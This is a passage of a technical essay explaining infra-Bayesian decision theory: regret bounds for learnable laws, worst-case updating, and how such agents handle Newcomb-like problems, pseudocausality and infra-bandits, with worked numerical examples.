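The regret of a policy against a law is its worst-case expected loss beyond that of the best policy:

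Reg(π, Λ, γ) = L(π, Λ, γ) − min L(π′, Λ, γ),

with the minimum over all policies π′. A class of laws is learnable if some family of policies, one for each γ, has regret tending to zero against every law in the class as γ tends to 1.

Requiring low regret in every environment that a law allows, measured against the best policy for that environment, would bring back the old problem. A law that allows every environment allows both versions of heaven and hell, and any policy has a regret of at least 1/2 in one of them. Under the definition above, this law is trivial because every policy has a worst-case expected loss of 1 and therefore zero regret.

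The theorem on Bayes-optimal policies also holds for laws, with almost the same proof. If every law in a countable, learnable class has a positive prior weight w(Λ), the policies that minimise the weighted sum of worst-case losses learn the class. Traps are still as much of a problem, because the two heaven-or-hell environments are themselves laws.

### Missing the truth and having a true law

Call a law true of an environment μ if, for every policy, the distribution that the policy and μ produce together belongs to the law's credal set. The maximum over the set is then at least as large as the real expected loss, so

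L(π, μ, γ) ≤ min L(π′, Λ, γ) + Reg(π, Λ, γ).

This inequality expresses the central idea of infra-Bayesianism. The environment μ need not be in the agent's hypothesis class. If the class contains a law that is true of μ, an agent that learns the class has a loss no higher than the lowest loss that the law can guarantee, plus a regret that goes to zero as the agent becomes more patient. If several laws are true of μ, the best guarantee applies.

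In the example of the shopkeeper by the river, Bayes' rule settled on the weather model that was wrong about floods, because the other model was worse about drizzle. We can replace these models with two laws that give the daily probability of a flood as 0.02 and 0.10. Neither law specifies whether days without floods are dry or wet. The best worst-case loss is 0.02 a day under the first law, achieved without sandbags, and 0.05 under the second, achieved with them. The shopkeeper can soon tell the laws apart by counting floods, so the class is learnable. The second law is true, so a shopkeeper who learns the class will lose at most about 0.05 a day in the long run, compared with 0.10 for the Bayesian. That bound would hold even if the drizzle followed no computable rule.

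The strength of the guarantee depends on the best true law in the class. If the only true one is the law that allows everything, the guarantee is a loss of at most 1, which was already certain. Infra-Bayesianism therefore still has to assume that the class contains an informative true law, and it gives no reason to believe this to someone who doubts it. But this assumption is much easier to meet than realizability. Kosoy compares it with the usual defence of Solomonoff induction, that the universe is simple. For an agent with limited computing power, the universe would also have to be easy to compute, and it isn't. An infra-Bayesian agent only needs the universe to have some simple, easily computed properties that it can exploit.

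### Is this just assuming the worst?

A reader of the infra-Bayesian sequence found worst-case reasoning suspicious. In the worst case, a person has a stroke in the next few seconds, and nobody chooses their policies by how well they would do then. Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesian agents don't either, since they have a prior over many laws and take the worst case only within each one:

Σ w(Λ) · L(π, Λ, γ)

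One law may put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke in the next few seconds. If the law is true, the agent can learn it and plan accordingly. In Kosoy's view, the theory assumes the worst only about what the agent cannot know, not about everything it doesn't know at the start.

Weighting the hypotheses can stop an unavoidable catastrophe from affecting the agent's choice. Suppose an agent gives 95 per cent to the law that it is facing ordinary levers, and 5 per cent to a law under which anything may happen, including a meteor strike that leaves it with the maximum loss of 1 whatever it does. The weighted sum is 0.95 times the loss from the levers, plus 0.05. The 0.05 is the same for every policy, so the agent plays the levers as it would without the second law. Diffractor and Vanessa stress that a hypothesis drops out of the decision whenever all policies do equally well under it, however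 good or bad the outcome. If the agent instead put both possibilities into one credal set, with no weights, the worst case would always be the meteor strike, and the agent would have no reason to prefer any lever.

The reader who brought up the meteor pointed out that some things are still worth doing before it hits, such as saying goodbye. Suppose a phone call home reduces the loss under the meteor law from 1 to 0.9. If the meteor law has a weight of 5 per cent, the call lowers the expected loss by 0.005, so the agent calls only if doing so adds less than about 0.005 to its loss in the ordinary game. With Knightian uncertainty between the two possibilities, the worst case is 0.9 with the call and 1 without it, so the agent will call almost regardless of how much this adds to its loss in the ordinary game. It therefore matters a great deal which uncertainties receive weights, and the formalism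 leaves that decision to whoever writes down the hypotheses.

The agent's weights also need a justification if the truth lies outside its hypothesis class. Kosoy answers that the weights apply to laws, and that the class probably contains some law that describes the truth more coarsely. One could start from a simplicity prior over hypotheses too complex to use, and replace each with a manageable law that is true whenever the original is. The weights can also be read more modestly, as how much regret the agent will tolerate against each law. Complicated laws take longer to learn, so it makes sense to give less weight to regret against them. If even this is too definite, the agent can use a set of priors over laws.

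### Betting against Omega

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a bet to argue against ordinary Bayesian agents. There are two yes-or-no questions, A and B, and each of the four combinations of answers has probability 1/4. Omega, who knows the answers and can predict how its opponent will bet, chooses which question to ask. The opponent can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

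Bob, a Bayesian, believes that Omega's choice of question has nothing to do with the answers, so he expects any bet to win half the time, for an expected gain of 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 dollars. Suppose he would bet on yes for either question.

| Answer to A | Answer to B | Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | either | +1.10 |
| yes | no | B | −1 |
| no | yes | A | −1 |
| no | no | either | −1 |

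Bob wins only if he would have been right on both questions, which happens a quarter of the time. He therefore loses an average of 0.75 − 0.275 = 0.475 dollars a round. Over 100 rounds, he loses 47.50 dollars on average, although he expects to win 5 dollars.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, also gives each combination of answers a probability of 1/4, but she leaves Omega's choice of question open. Her credal set contains every distribution with those probabilities, including the one in the table. Her worst-case result from betting on both questions is therefore −0.475, whichever sides she picks. If she bets on only one, it is −0.50, because Omega can ask that question exactly when she would be wrong. Declining to bet gives 0 whatever Omega does, so she declines.

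Her caution costs her money if Omega is harmless. If Omega picked its questions by coin toss, she would give up 5 cents a round on average by not betting. If she also had a law for this case and gave it a weight of w, betting would be worth 0.05w − 0.475(1 − w), and she would bet if w were above about 0.905.

Bob can justify declining and still be a Bayesian, but only if he stops believing that the right answer doesn't depend on his bet. As long as he believes this, one of the two answers must seem at least 50 per cent likely, whatever he has learned about Omega, and he expects to gain at least 5 cents by betting on it. He could instead adopt the hypothesis "Whichever side I bet on, I lose three times out of four", which describes an ordinary environment, a bandit with the three levers "yes", "no" and "decline". *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* allows for this way out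 but objects that it commits Bob to an odd view of causes. The view is odd, since his bet doesn't change the answer, but the hypothesis still gives the right probabilities.

Suppose Bob gives this contrary environment a prior weight of 1 per cent and the fair one 99 per cent. Each lost bet multiplies the odds of the contrary environment by 1.5, and each win halves them. He stops betting when the contrary environment's weight passes about 9.5 per cent, which typically takes around 18 rounds and costs him about 8.50 dollars. So the fault lies in an assumption that many Bayesians would make, and a Bayesian who doesn't make it learns to decline the bets.

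Bob still has to get more right than Ingrid does. He needs a hypothesis about how Omega selects its questions, and Omega can exploit one that is too simple. For example, Omega might favour questions that Bob will answer correctly until he has won 15 of the first 20 rounds and gained 11.50 dollars, and then turn against him. With the same two hypotheses as before, Bob then takes about 82 more rounds to give up and loses about 39 dollars in them. A Bayesian with more hypotheses would do better, but Omega could look for a trick that those hypotheses leave out. Ingrid doesn't need a hypothesis about how Omega selects questions, because her law is true of all these Omegas from the start.

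Bob would do better to choose his bets by tossing a coin than to decline, provided that Omega couldn't foresee the toss. He would win half his bets and gain 5 cents a round. But a Bayesian who considers the answer independent of the bet never has a positive reason to toss the coin, because the expected gain from tossing is only the average of the expected gains from the two bets. Ingrid does have a reason if her law includes a fair coin whose toss Omega can't foresee, because tossing it secures 5 cents a round whatever the questions are, while declining gains her nothing.

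### Learning something without abandoning the plan

Ingrid settled on her policy before the game began. An agent could always choose a complete policy at the start and follow it forever, and the theory so far would be enough. In practice, agents want to revise their beliefs as they go. But an agent that uses a worst-case rule can abandon a plan that was right if it updates in the obvious way, by conditioning every distribution in the credal set on the new observation.

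Diffractor and Vanessa give an example, restated here in losses. An agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". In the Copy environment, the agent loses 0 if it names the side that came up and 1 if it doesn't. In the Reverse environment, the agent loses 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, the agent loses 1 for saying "heads" and 0 for saying "tails". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in.

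If the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in Copy and does no harm in Reverse. That leaves two plans, which differ only in what the agent says after heads. Saying "heads" after heads gives the plan an expected loss of 0 in Copy and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 in Reverse. Saying "tails" after heads gives it an expected loss of 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse. The worst cases are 0.75 and 0.5, so the best plan is to always say "tails".

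Now the coin lands heads. This had probability one half in both environments, so conditioning leaves both in the set. Saying "heads" gives a loss of 0 in Copy and 1 in Reverse, and saying "tails" gives a loss of 1 in Copy and 0 in Reverse. Either answer has a worst-case loss of 1, so the agent no longer prefers the one it planned. A bonus of 0.01 for saying "heads" would be enough to make it switch, although the complete plan with "heads" would still have a worst-case loss of 0.745.

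The agent no longer accounts for what would have happened on tails. Before the coin landed, Reverse was the worse environment for a plan with "heads", because it included an unavoidable loss on tails. The worst case applies to the whole plan, but conditioning discards the half that covers tails.

Infra-Bayesianism repairs this by attaching two numbers to each distribution. An affine measure is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset. Its value for a loss function f is

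λ · E_μ[f] + b,

and the agent looks for the policy whose largest value over the set is smallest. At the start, every distribution has λ = 1 and b = 0. When the agent learns that its history lies in a set O, it updates each pair, in the form that Aryal and colleagues use, as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμ restricted to O, b + λ · E_μ[f outside O])

The first part removes the histories that the observation has ruled out, without rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The second adds to the offset the expected loss that the agent's plan would have had in the removed histories. In the example, the agent would have said "tails" if the coin had landed tails, for a loss of 0 in Copy and 0.5 in Reverse. Tails had a probability of one half, so the offsets are 0 and 0.25.

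| After the coin lands heads | Scale | Offset | Value of saying "heads" | Value of saying "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reverse | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Worst case | | | 0.75 | 0.5 |

These are the numbers from before the coin landed, and the agent says "tails" as planned. A final step rescales the values to the usual range without changing their order.

Oddly, this consistency makes the right action after heads depend on what the agent would have done after tails. Suppose it had foolishly planned to say "heads" after tails. The offsets would then be 0.5 for Copy and 0.25 for Reverse. Saying "heads" would have a worst case of 0.75 and saying "tails" a worst case of 1, so the agent should now say "heads". To update correctly, it has to remember its plans for situations that can no longer arise. An ordinary Bayesian doesn't have to, because with a single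 distribution the offset adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it never affects a choice and the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

The prior over laws changes in a similar way, but the probability that a hypothesis gave to the observation is replaced by a difference between two worst-case expected losses. The difference is the law's worst-case expected loss if the loss after the observation were 1, minus its worst-case expected loss if that loss were 0. Both terms include the planned losses for cases where the observation does not occur. For an ordinary distribution, this difference is the probability of the observation.

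For the urn with at most 25 red balls, the update depends on the loss a black ball would have brought. Suppose the agent draws a red ball. If the loss from a black ball would have been 0, the two worst cases are 0.25 and 0, and the law's weight is multiplied by their difference, 0.25. If it would have been 1, both worst cases are 1, since the urn may hold no red balls. The difference is then zero and the law drops out, although red was quite possible under it, because nothing the agent did after drawing red could have improved the worst case. The weight of a law after an update therefore depends both on how well the law fits the evidence and on how much the agent's later actions can change the worst case under it.

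## What should an agent learn to do when its environment predicts its policy?

In the betting game, Omega used its forecasts of Bob's bets to choose its questions, and Ingrid protected herself by declining to bet. In other games, a predictor rewards some policies and penalises others, so an agent does well only if its hypotheses describe how the events it encounters depend on its policy. A hypothesis that describes an ordinary environment, which responds only to past actions, can't represent this dependence.

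### Three problems that divide decision theories

The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and a closed box. It can take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor called Omega has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted one-boxing, and nothing if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this, including that Omega is almost always right.

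Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects. The choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and two-boxing brings $1,000 more whatever that box contains, so the theory recommends two-boxing. Evidential decision theory judges an action by the results to expect given that the agent takes it. If Omega is right 99 per cent of the time, one-boxers get $990,000 on average and two-boxers get $11,000, so this theory recommends one-boxing, as it does whenever Omega's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

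Evidential decision theory does worse in a problem called XOR blackmail. A house has a 1 per cent chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what the owner will do. The blackmailer sends a letter asking for $1,000 in exactly two cases: there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will refuse. An owner who gets the letter and pays can be sure that the house has no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites. Owners who pay get the letter whenever their house has no termites, which is 99 per cent of the time, so their average cost is $10,990, compared with $10,000 for owners who refuse.

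Causal and evidential decision theory both fail in counterfactual mugging. In this problem, a predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that pays gains an average of $4,950 per game. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $100, so both theories recommend refusing.

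An agent that follows functional decision theory or updateless decision theory chooses the more profitable policy in all three problems. A functional agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere, including in Omega's prediction. Before observing anything, an updateless agent picks the policy with the best expected result, then sticks to it. Kosoy treats the two as much the same theory, and told AXRP that nobody had fully formalised the idea before infra-Bayesianism.

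| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional or updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two-box | one-box | one-box |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | pay | refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | refuse | pay |

### What ordinary learners do

Philosophers usually assume that the agent already understands the problem. Kosoy instead asks what an agent would learn if it faced the same problem repeatedly without being told how the predictor works.

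Bell, Linsefors and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021) that Newcomb's problem is an ordinary learning problem if Omega predicts the action itself with a fixed accuracy and can foresee any randomising the agent does. The agent finds that one-boxing usually brings $1,000,000 and two-boxing usually brings $1,000, so it learns to one-box, just as it would learn to choose the better option in a bandit problem.

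It becomes harder if Omega knows only the probabilities with which the agent chooses. Bell and colleagues consider this more realistic for AI systems, which can make choices that look random while their source code reveals the probabilities. In their version, the closed box is full with probability p, where p is the agent's own probability of one-boxing. With their rewards converted to losses between 0 and 1, the expected losses are:

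- one-boxing: 1 − 2p/3
- two-boxing: 2/3 − 2p/3
- the policy as a whole: 2/3 − p/3

Whatever the policy's probability p of one-boxing, two-boxing has a loss 1/3 lower than one-boxing, but the policy's average loss falls as p rises. The best policy is therefore to always one-box, which has a loss of 1/3, compared with 2/3 for always two-boxing.

Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners, a standard type of reinforcement learner. Such a learner estimates the loss that follows each action and usually takes the action with the lowest estimate, but sometimes tries the others. Suppose it one-boxes 99 per cent of the time. Its average loss is then 0.34 when it one-boxes and 0.007 when it two-boxes, so it switches to two-boxing. Once it two-boxes 99 per cent of the time, the average losses are 0.99 for one-boxing and 0.66 for two-boxing, so its estimates still favour two-boxing. Both comparisons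 are accurate, but switching has almost doubled the learner's overall average loss.

A company testing self-driving cars could make a similar mistake. It might randomly choose each day whether its cars drive cautiously or assertively, and find that caution prevents accidents and adds little travel time. But during the experiment, other drivers don't know which kind of day it is. If the cars always drive cautiously, people will learn that they can cut in front of them, and the results will no longer apply.

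Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the lowest expected loss when the predictor expects that policy. They prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a strongly ratifiable one. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that its probability of taking the action it estimates to be best approaches one. In their version of Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is strongly ratifiable. The theorem also applies to counterfactual mugging, where refusing after heads has a lower expected loss than paying under any fixed policy, so these learners can't settle on paying.

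Learners that stop exploring only have to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions they take are equally good. Any policy that never randomises meets it, including one-boxing. An agent could therefore settle on one-boxing by luck, if it stopped trying two-boxing early enough.

Every problem in which the predictor responds continuously to the agent's probabilities has a strongly ratifiable policy, but a learner may not find it. In Death in Damascus, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death chooses between the two cities with the same probabilities as the traveller. A traveller who always makes the same choice always dies, while one who tosses a fair coin survives half the time. The even split is the best policy and the only strongly ratifiable one. But a learner that at any given time favours one action and only rarely tries the other can't converge to an even split,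 so its policy never converges.

Learners whose probabilities change smoothly with their estimates can do better. In a variant where dying in Aleppo is less bad, simulations of such learners reliably found the best policy, fleeing with probability 2/3, as long as the learners reduced their randomness slowly. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which even these learners almost surely never converge.

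A learner could avoid this by estimating the loss of whole policies instead of single actions. Exp3 could do this by treating each policy as one option. But with 20 possible observations and two actions, there are about a million policies. Kosoy regards this approach as blind trial and error because the learner doesn't use the regularities that connect one policy's results with another's.

### A state that contains the prediction

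Infra-Bayesianism can express such a regularity as a law, but a law is built from a set of worlds that each respond only to actions. Diffractor and Vanessa get round this with a worst-case calculation in which the agent first fixes a policy, and an imaginary adversary called Murphy then picks the worst world in the set. Murphy's choice can depend on the policy even though no single world does. If the worst world is always one where the prediction is correct, the law behaves like a world with a predictor.

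For this to work, Murphy must never gain by choosing a wrong prediction. Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* ensures this with fuzzy laws, in which the probabilities in a distribution may add up to less than one. The missing probability belongs to histories that would involve a logical contradiction. The agent calculates the expected loss by adding up the losses of the remaining histories, weighted by their probabilities, without rescaling those probabilities to add up to one. The contradictory histories therefore add nothing to the loss, which makes them useless to Murphy.

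The model that generates the law is a supra-POMDP. A POMDP is a standard model of a world whose state the agent can observe only in part. In the "supra" version, each state and action lead to a set of possible distributions over the next state, and probability can go missing. For a Newcomb-like problem it works as follows:

1. The state records a predicted policy for the current round, together with the observations in the round so far. The agent sees only the observations.
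2. At the start of a round, the predicted policy can be any policy. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about it, so Murphy chooses.
3. If the agent's action agrees with the predicted policy, the next observation has the probabilities that the problem prescribes for an agent with that policy.
4. If the action contradicts the predicted policy, the set of next states contains only a distribution with a total probability of zero, and the whole branch vanishes.
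5. After the last step of the round, the model returns to step 2.

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, let the loss be 0 for receiving $1,000,000 and 1 for receiving $1,000. Murphy can choose a correct or a wrong prediction, but a wrong one makes the branch vanish, which counts as a loss of 0. A correct prediction gives a loss of 0 if the agent one-boxes and 1 if it two-boxes. These are also the worst-case losses for each choice, so the agent one-boxes. Aryal and colleagues have simulated an infra-Bayesian agent that does so.

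In the other two problems, a wrong prediction may be exposed only some of the time, so they show more of how the method works. For XOR blackmail, let the loss be 0 if the owner loses nothing, 0.001 for $1,000 and 1 for $1,000,000. Suppose the owner's policy is to pay and Murphy picks the prediction "refuse". With probability 0.99 there are no termites and no letter, so the loss is 0. With probability 0.01 there are termites and a letter, the owner pays, and the branch vanishes. The total is 0, so Murphy prefers the correct prediction, which gives 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099.

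For counterfactual mugging, the loss is 0 for gaining $10,000, 1 for losing $100, and about 0.99 for no change.

| Problem and policy | Loss if Murphy predicts "pay" | Loss if Murphy predicts "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: pay | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| Blackmail: refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mugging: pay | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Mugging: refuse | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The agent therefore refuses the blackmailer and pays the mugger. In every row, the worst-case loss equals the policy's true expected loss against a perfect predictor.

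The agent still pays the mugger after seeing the coin land heads, because its update rule keeps track of outcomes the observation has ruled out. Heads had a probability of one half, so each prediction now has a scale of 0.5. The offset is the expected loss from tails, which is 0 if Omega predicted "pay" and 0.495 if it predicted "refuse". The total expected losses under these two predictions are 0.5 and 0.495 if the agent pays, and 0 and 0.99 if it refuses. These are the same numbers as before the toss, so the agent has no reason to change its mind and needs no prior commitment. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes this behaviour as more or less equivalent to functional decision theory.

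### When nobody tests the prediction

The method fails on one version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing it full. A policy now needs two parts, one for an empty box and one for a full box. The loss is 0 for $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing.

| If the box is empty | If the box is full | Loss against a perfect predictor | Worst-case loss under the law |
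|---|---|---|---|
| one-box | one-box | 0 | 1 |
| one-box | two-box | 1 | 1 |
| two-box | one-box | 0 | 0.999 |
| two-box | two-box | 0.999 | 0.999 |

An agent that one-boxes when the box is full would always find it full and get $1,000,000. But Murphy can choose the wrong prediction that it would two-box. The box is then empty, so the agent never faces a full one and its actions never contradict the prediction. The agent learns to expect an empty box and takes the $1,000. Its plan for a full box doesn't affect its worst-case loss, so it may well plan to two-box, which would make Omega's prediction correct.

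If the prediction concerns an empty box instead, the method works. Suppose Omega leaves the box empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it empty. An agent that would one-box in that case can't find the box empty, because its action would contradict the prediction. It finds the box full and can even take both boxes. *Belief functions and decision theory*, a post in the original 2020 series on infra-Bayesianism, explains that perfect predictors cause no trouble when an agent has to accept a worse result in a bad situation to prevent that situation, as it does here. They do cause trouble if a good situation can arise only when the agent would accept a worse result in it, because a wrong prediction then keeps the agent out of that situation.

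A small chance of error by Omega solves the problem if the game goes on long enough. Suppose Omega fills the box 1 per cent of the time even when it predicts two-boxing on a full box. A wrong prediction now has a 1 per cent chance of being exposed in each round. This hardly matters to Murphy in a single round, but a contradiction erases the whole history, including the losses from all earlier rounds. After 100 rounds of wrong predictions, only 37 per cent of the probability is left, and after 500, less than 1 per cent.

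Murphy's best strategy is therefore to make up to about 100 wrong predictions and otherwise predict correctly. The table gives the worst-case loss per round for an agent that one-boxes when the box is full and two-boxes when it is empty. Loss now runs from 0 for getting $1,001,000 to 1 for getting nothing, so getting $1,000,000 is a loss of 0.001.

| Rounds | One-box if full, two-box if empty | Always two-box |
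|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.989 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.989 |

The policies tie in one round, but in a long game one-boxing on a full box is clearly better, and its loss approaches the true optimum. This takes more rounds the lower Omega's error rate is. With an error rate of one in a million, the worst-case loss would drop to 0.037 only after about ten million rounds, so in practice an almost perfect predictor is nearly as troublesome as a perfect one.

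If Omega never makes mistakes, the agent can supply the noise itself. Kosoy suggests that a biased coin occasionally reverse the agent's intended action, and that Omega fill the box according to the resulting action. The box is then sometimes full even if Omega predicts that the agent intends to two-box, so a wrong prediction can be detected. The occasional unintended actions slightly reduce the agent's reward. Another solution assigns infinitesimal probabilities to events that never happen, which makes the mathematics much more complicated. Kosoy told AXRP that both solutions seem a little hacky, though learning algorithms often need some randomness to explore anyway.

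### Pseudocausality

Pseudocausality separates the problems the method can solve from the one it can't. A Newcomb-like problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that any policy π is also optimal whenever every history that can occur under π is compatible with π*. In other words, any policy that does worse than π* must sometimes act differently from π* in a situation that can arise under the worse policy.

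Transparent Newcomb violates pseudocausality when the predictor perfectly predicts what the agent would do if it saw a full box. An agent that always two-boxes sees an empty box, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The good policy, which one-boxes only when the box is full, would also take both boxes if it saw an empty one. The two policies differ only in what they would do with a full box, which the constant two-boxer never sees. Kosoy describes pseudocausality as allowing a predictor to punish an agent for what it would do in other circumstances, but not if those circumstances have probability zero.

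The main theorem is about a pseudocausal problem that repeats forever. As the discount γ tends to 1, the lowest worst-case loss under the fuzzy law converges to the lowest true loss in the problem. Any family of policies that becomes optimal for the law in this limit also becomes optimal for the problem.

The worst-case loss is never below the true loss, because Murphy can always choose the correct prediction. For the other half of the proof, suppose the agent plays π* in every round, with true loss L* per round. Murphy can raise the loss in a round above L* only by making a wrong prediction. If that prediction could never be detected, every history in the round would be compatible with π*. The predicted policy would then be optimal by pseudocausality, and the loss would be L*. So some probability must vanish in every round where Murphy raises the loss above L*, and there is a number s below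 1 such that at most a share s of the probability survives each such round.

After m of these rounds, the surviving probability is at most sᵐ, which limits the total loss. If m is small, the rounds hardly matter to a patient agent, because their total weight is at most 1 − γᵐ. For example, if s = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, up to 500 wrong predictions add at most 0.005 to the agent's loss, and with more than 500 the entire loss is below 0.007. Murphy therefore gains little in either case, and nothing in the limit.

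An agent that learns a class containing this law therefore ends up with the result updateless decision theory recommends. But *Belief functions and decision theory* says that analysing these problems by assuming the agent already has the right hypothesis is, in a sense, cheating, and that a much more interesting question is whether an agent with a broad prior can learn that hypothesis.

### Does the method assume its answer?

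In the 2020 version, a contradicted prediction sent the agent to "Nirvana", a special observation with infinite reward. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he avoids any prediction that has even the slightest chance of being contradicted. That solves the noisy version of transparent Newcomb in a single round, but the infinite reward looks arbitrary, and Kosoy told AXRP that she introduced it as an ad hoc device. She and Appel later noticed that they didn't need it if they allowed an empty set of outcomes, which represents an impossible event. The vanishing branches of fuzzy laws developed from this idea.

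One critic objected that the trick only seems to explain one-boxing. The designer marks the cases in which Omega is wrong and assigns them an infinite reward so that the worst-case rule excludes them. The critic argued that the designer could simply cross those cases out. The agent would then compare one-boxing for $1,000,000 with two-boxing for $1,000, which requires no new theory of probability. On this view, the failure on transparent Newcomb shows that the method returns the assumptions the designer put in and doesn't explain how to reason about what would happen if one acted differently.

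Replacing infinite reward with vanishing branches doesn't answer this, because the designer still decides which branches vanish. The pessimism doesn't seem essential either, since an agent that assumed the best about Omega's prediction would also one-box if every contradiction brought an infinite loss. In Newcomb's problem, the method agrees with an evidential decision theorist who is certain that Omega is right, although the two choose differently in counterfactual mugging.

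Kosoy replies that the critic is looking at the wrong problem. She considers causal and evidential decision theory too simple for a useful comparison because they assume that the agent already knows how its world works, in whatever form the theory needs. She would instead compare an infra-Bayesian agent with a classical reinforcement learner, which can fail to reach the best result in repeated Newcomb-like games. The infra-Bayesian agent provably reaches the best result in all such games that are pseudocausal, given the right hypothesis.

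The critic is right about any single Newcomb-like problem, because the problem's description states what happens to an agent with each policy, and anyone who has it can compare the results and find the best one. But a learner doesn't start with the description, so it needs the possibility of a reliable predictor in the same form as its other hypotheses to test them against each other. For example, an agent might give equal weight to a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem and to a box that is full half the time whatever the agent does. If it one-boxes ten times and always finds the box full, the odds in favour of the predictor are about 1,000 to 1. If the box had been empty even once, the agent would have rejected the predictor hypothesis and started to two-box. The method makes this kind of learning possible for problems like counterfactual mugging, where no ordinary environment exactly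 describes what Omega does.

An ordinary Bayesian could still do nearly as well in some of these problems. It might hypothesize that Omega pays after tails if the agent paid the last time the coin landed heads. This hypothesis describes an ordinary environment, and its predictions are correct as long as the agent's policy stays the same. A reasonably patient Bayesian with this hypothesis would pay. As with Bob's bets, though, the Bayesian needs a suitable false causal hypothesis for each new problem, while the law describes the predictor directly.

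### Should an agent plan for the impossible?

People disagree about what to expect of a rational agent in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. A simpler game makes the issue clearer. The agent sees a light, which is always red, and then chooses between one box and two. Omega fills the closed box if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing a green light. The best policy is to one-box on green and two-box on red, which always earns $1,001,000. The game isn't pseudocausal, because an agent that always two-boxes behaves the same as one following the best policy whenever the light is red.

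Kosoy leans towards thinking that we shouldn't expect agents to succeed in such games. A learner that observes something impossible under a hypothesis has to discard that hypothesis and act on the ones that remain. If the light turned green, the agent would know that it had misunderstood the game and would no longer have any reason to think that one-boxing is the better choice. To succeed, it would have to keep following a plan based on a hypothesis it knows is false. Kosoy suspects that a theorem would show this to be incompatible with learning.

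Kosoy also appeals to fairness. Any kind of agent will do badly on some problem designed to punish it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the decision theories that preceded functional decision theory, gives the example of a problem that rewards agents for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Nobody would take this as a reason to choose alphabetically, so a theory of rational choice has to exclude some problems as unfair. Kosoy thinks the fairness condition should include pseudocausality. When she spoke to AXRP in 2021, she was still unsure whether it was good enough.

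Defenders of full updatelessness can reply that Omega treats everyone alike in the game with the light, because it responds only to what an agent would do, not to how it decides. Agents that plan to one-box on green get $1,001,000, and the others get at most $1,000. If learning makes the better plan hard to adopt, these defenders expect a good learner to overcome the difficulty.

The formalism gives them some support. *Belief functions and decision theory* also considers hypotheses that assign results to policies directly, without a set of worlds that respond only to actions. With these hypotheses, an infra-Bayesian agent chooses exactly as an updateless one would, even in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. The theorem requires only that differences between policies in the distant future have little effect on the present.

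Such an agent can also learn, at least in simple cases. Suppose the only alternative it considers to the game with the light is that the light is sometimes green and the box is full half the time, whatever the agent plans. It could one-box on the first ten green lights and two-box after that. If the light is always red, Omega predicts one-boxing on green in every round, and the agent gets $1,001,000 each time. If the alternative is true, the agent loses $1,000 on each of the first ten green lights and then plays perfectly. A patient agent's regret is negligible in both cases, so a theorem of the kind Kosoy suspects can't cover every class of hypotheses.

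The drawback of this plan is that the agent reacts slowly to evidence that it was wrong. Ten rounds at $1,000 each cost little compared with what the plan can gain. But an observation that the agent thought impossible may also mean that it has misunderstood something more important, and continuing with the old plan could then cost much more.

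## How strong are the guarantees of worst-case learning, and what do they cost?

An agent can rely on a law, whether about a predictor or anything else, only after learning it. How long this takes depends on how much the laws leave unspecified and how many actions the agent has. Learning is easiest when nothing carries over from one round to the next.

### Infra-bandits

An infra-bandit is a law of this simple kind. It assigns a fixed credal set to each action, and in every round Murphy picks a distribution from the set for the action just taken. Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with three observations. After action X, observation 1 has a probability between 0.17 and 0.31. After action Y, observations 2 and 3 are equally likely, but the law doesn't specify how likely. If only observation 1 incurs a loss, the agent should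 take X, because Murphy could produce observation 1 every time the agent takes Y.

Any countable class of infra-bandits is learnable. The policy that learns ordinary bandits works here too: it usually takes the action with the lowest average loss so far, and tries the others more and more rarely without ever stopping. Let a* be the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss under the true law, and call that loss c. The proof then goes as follows:

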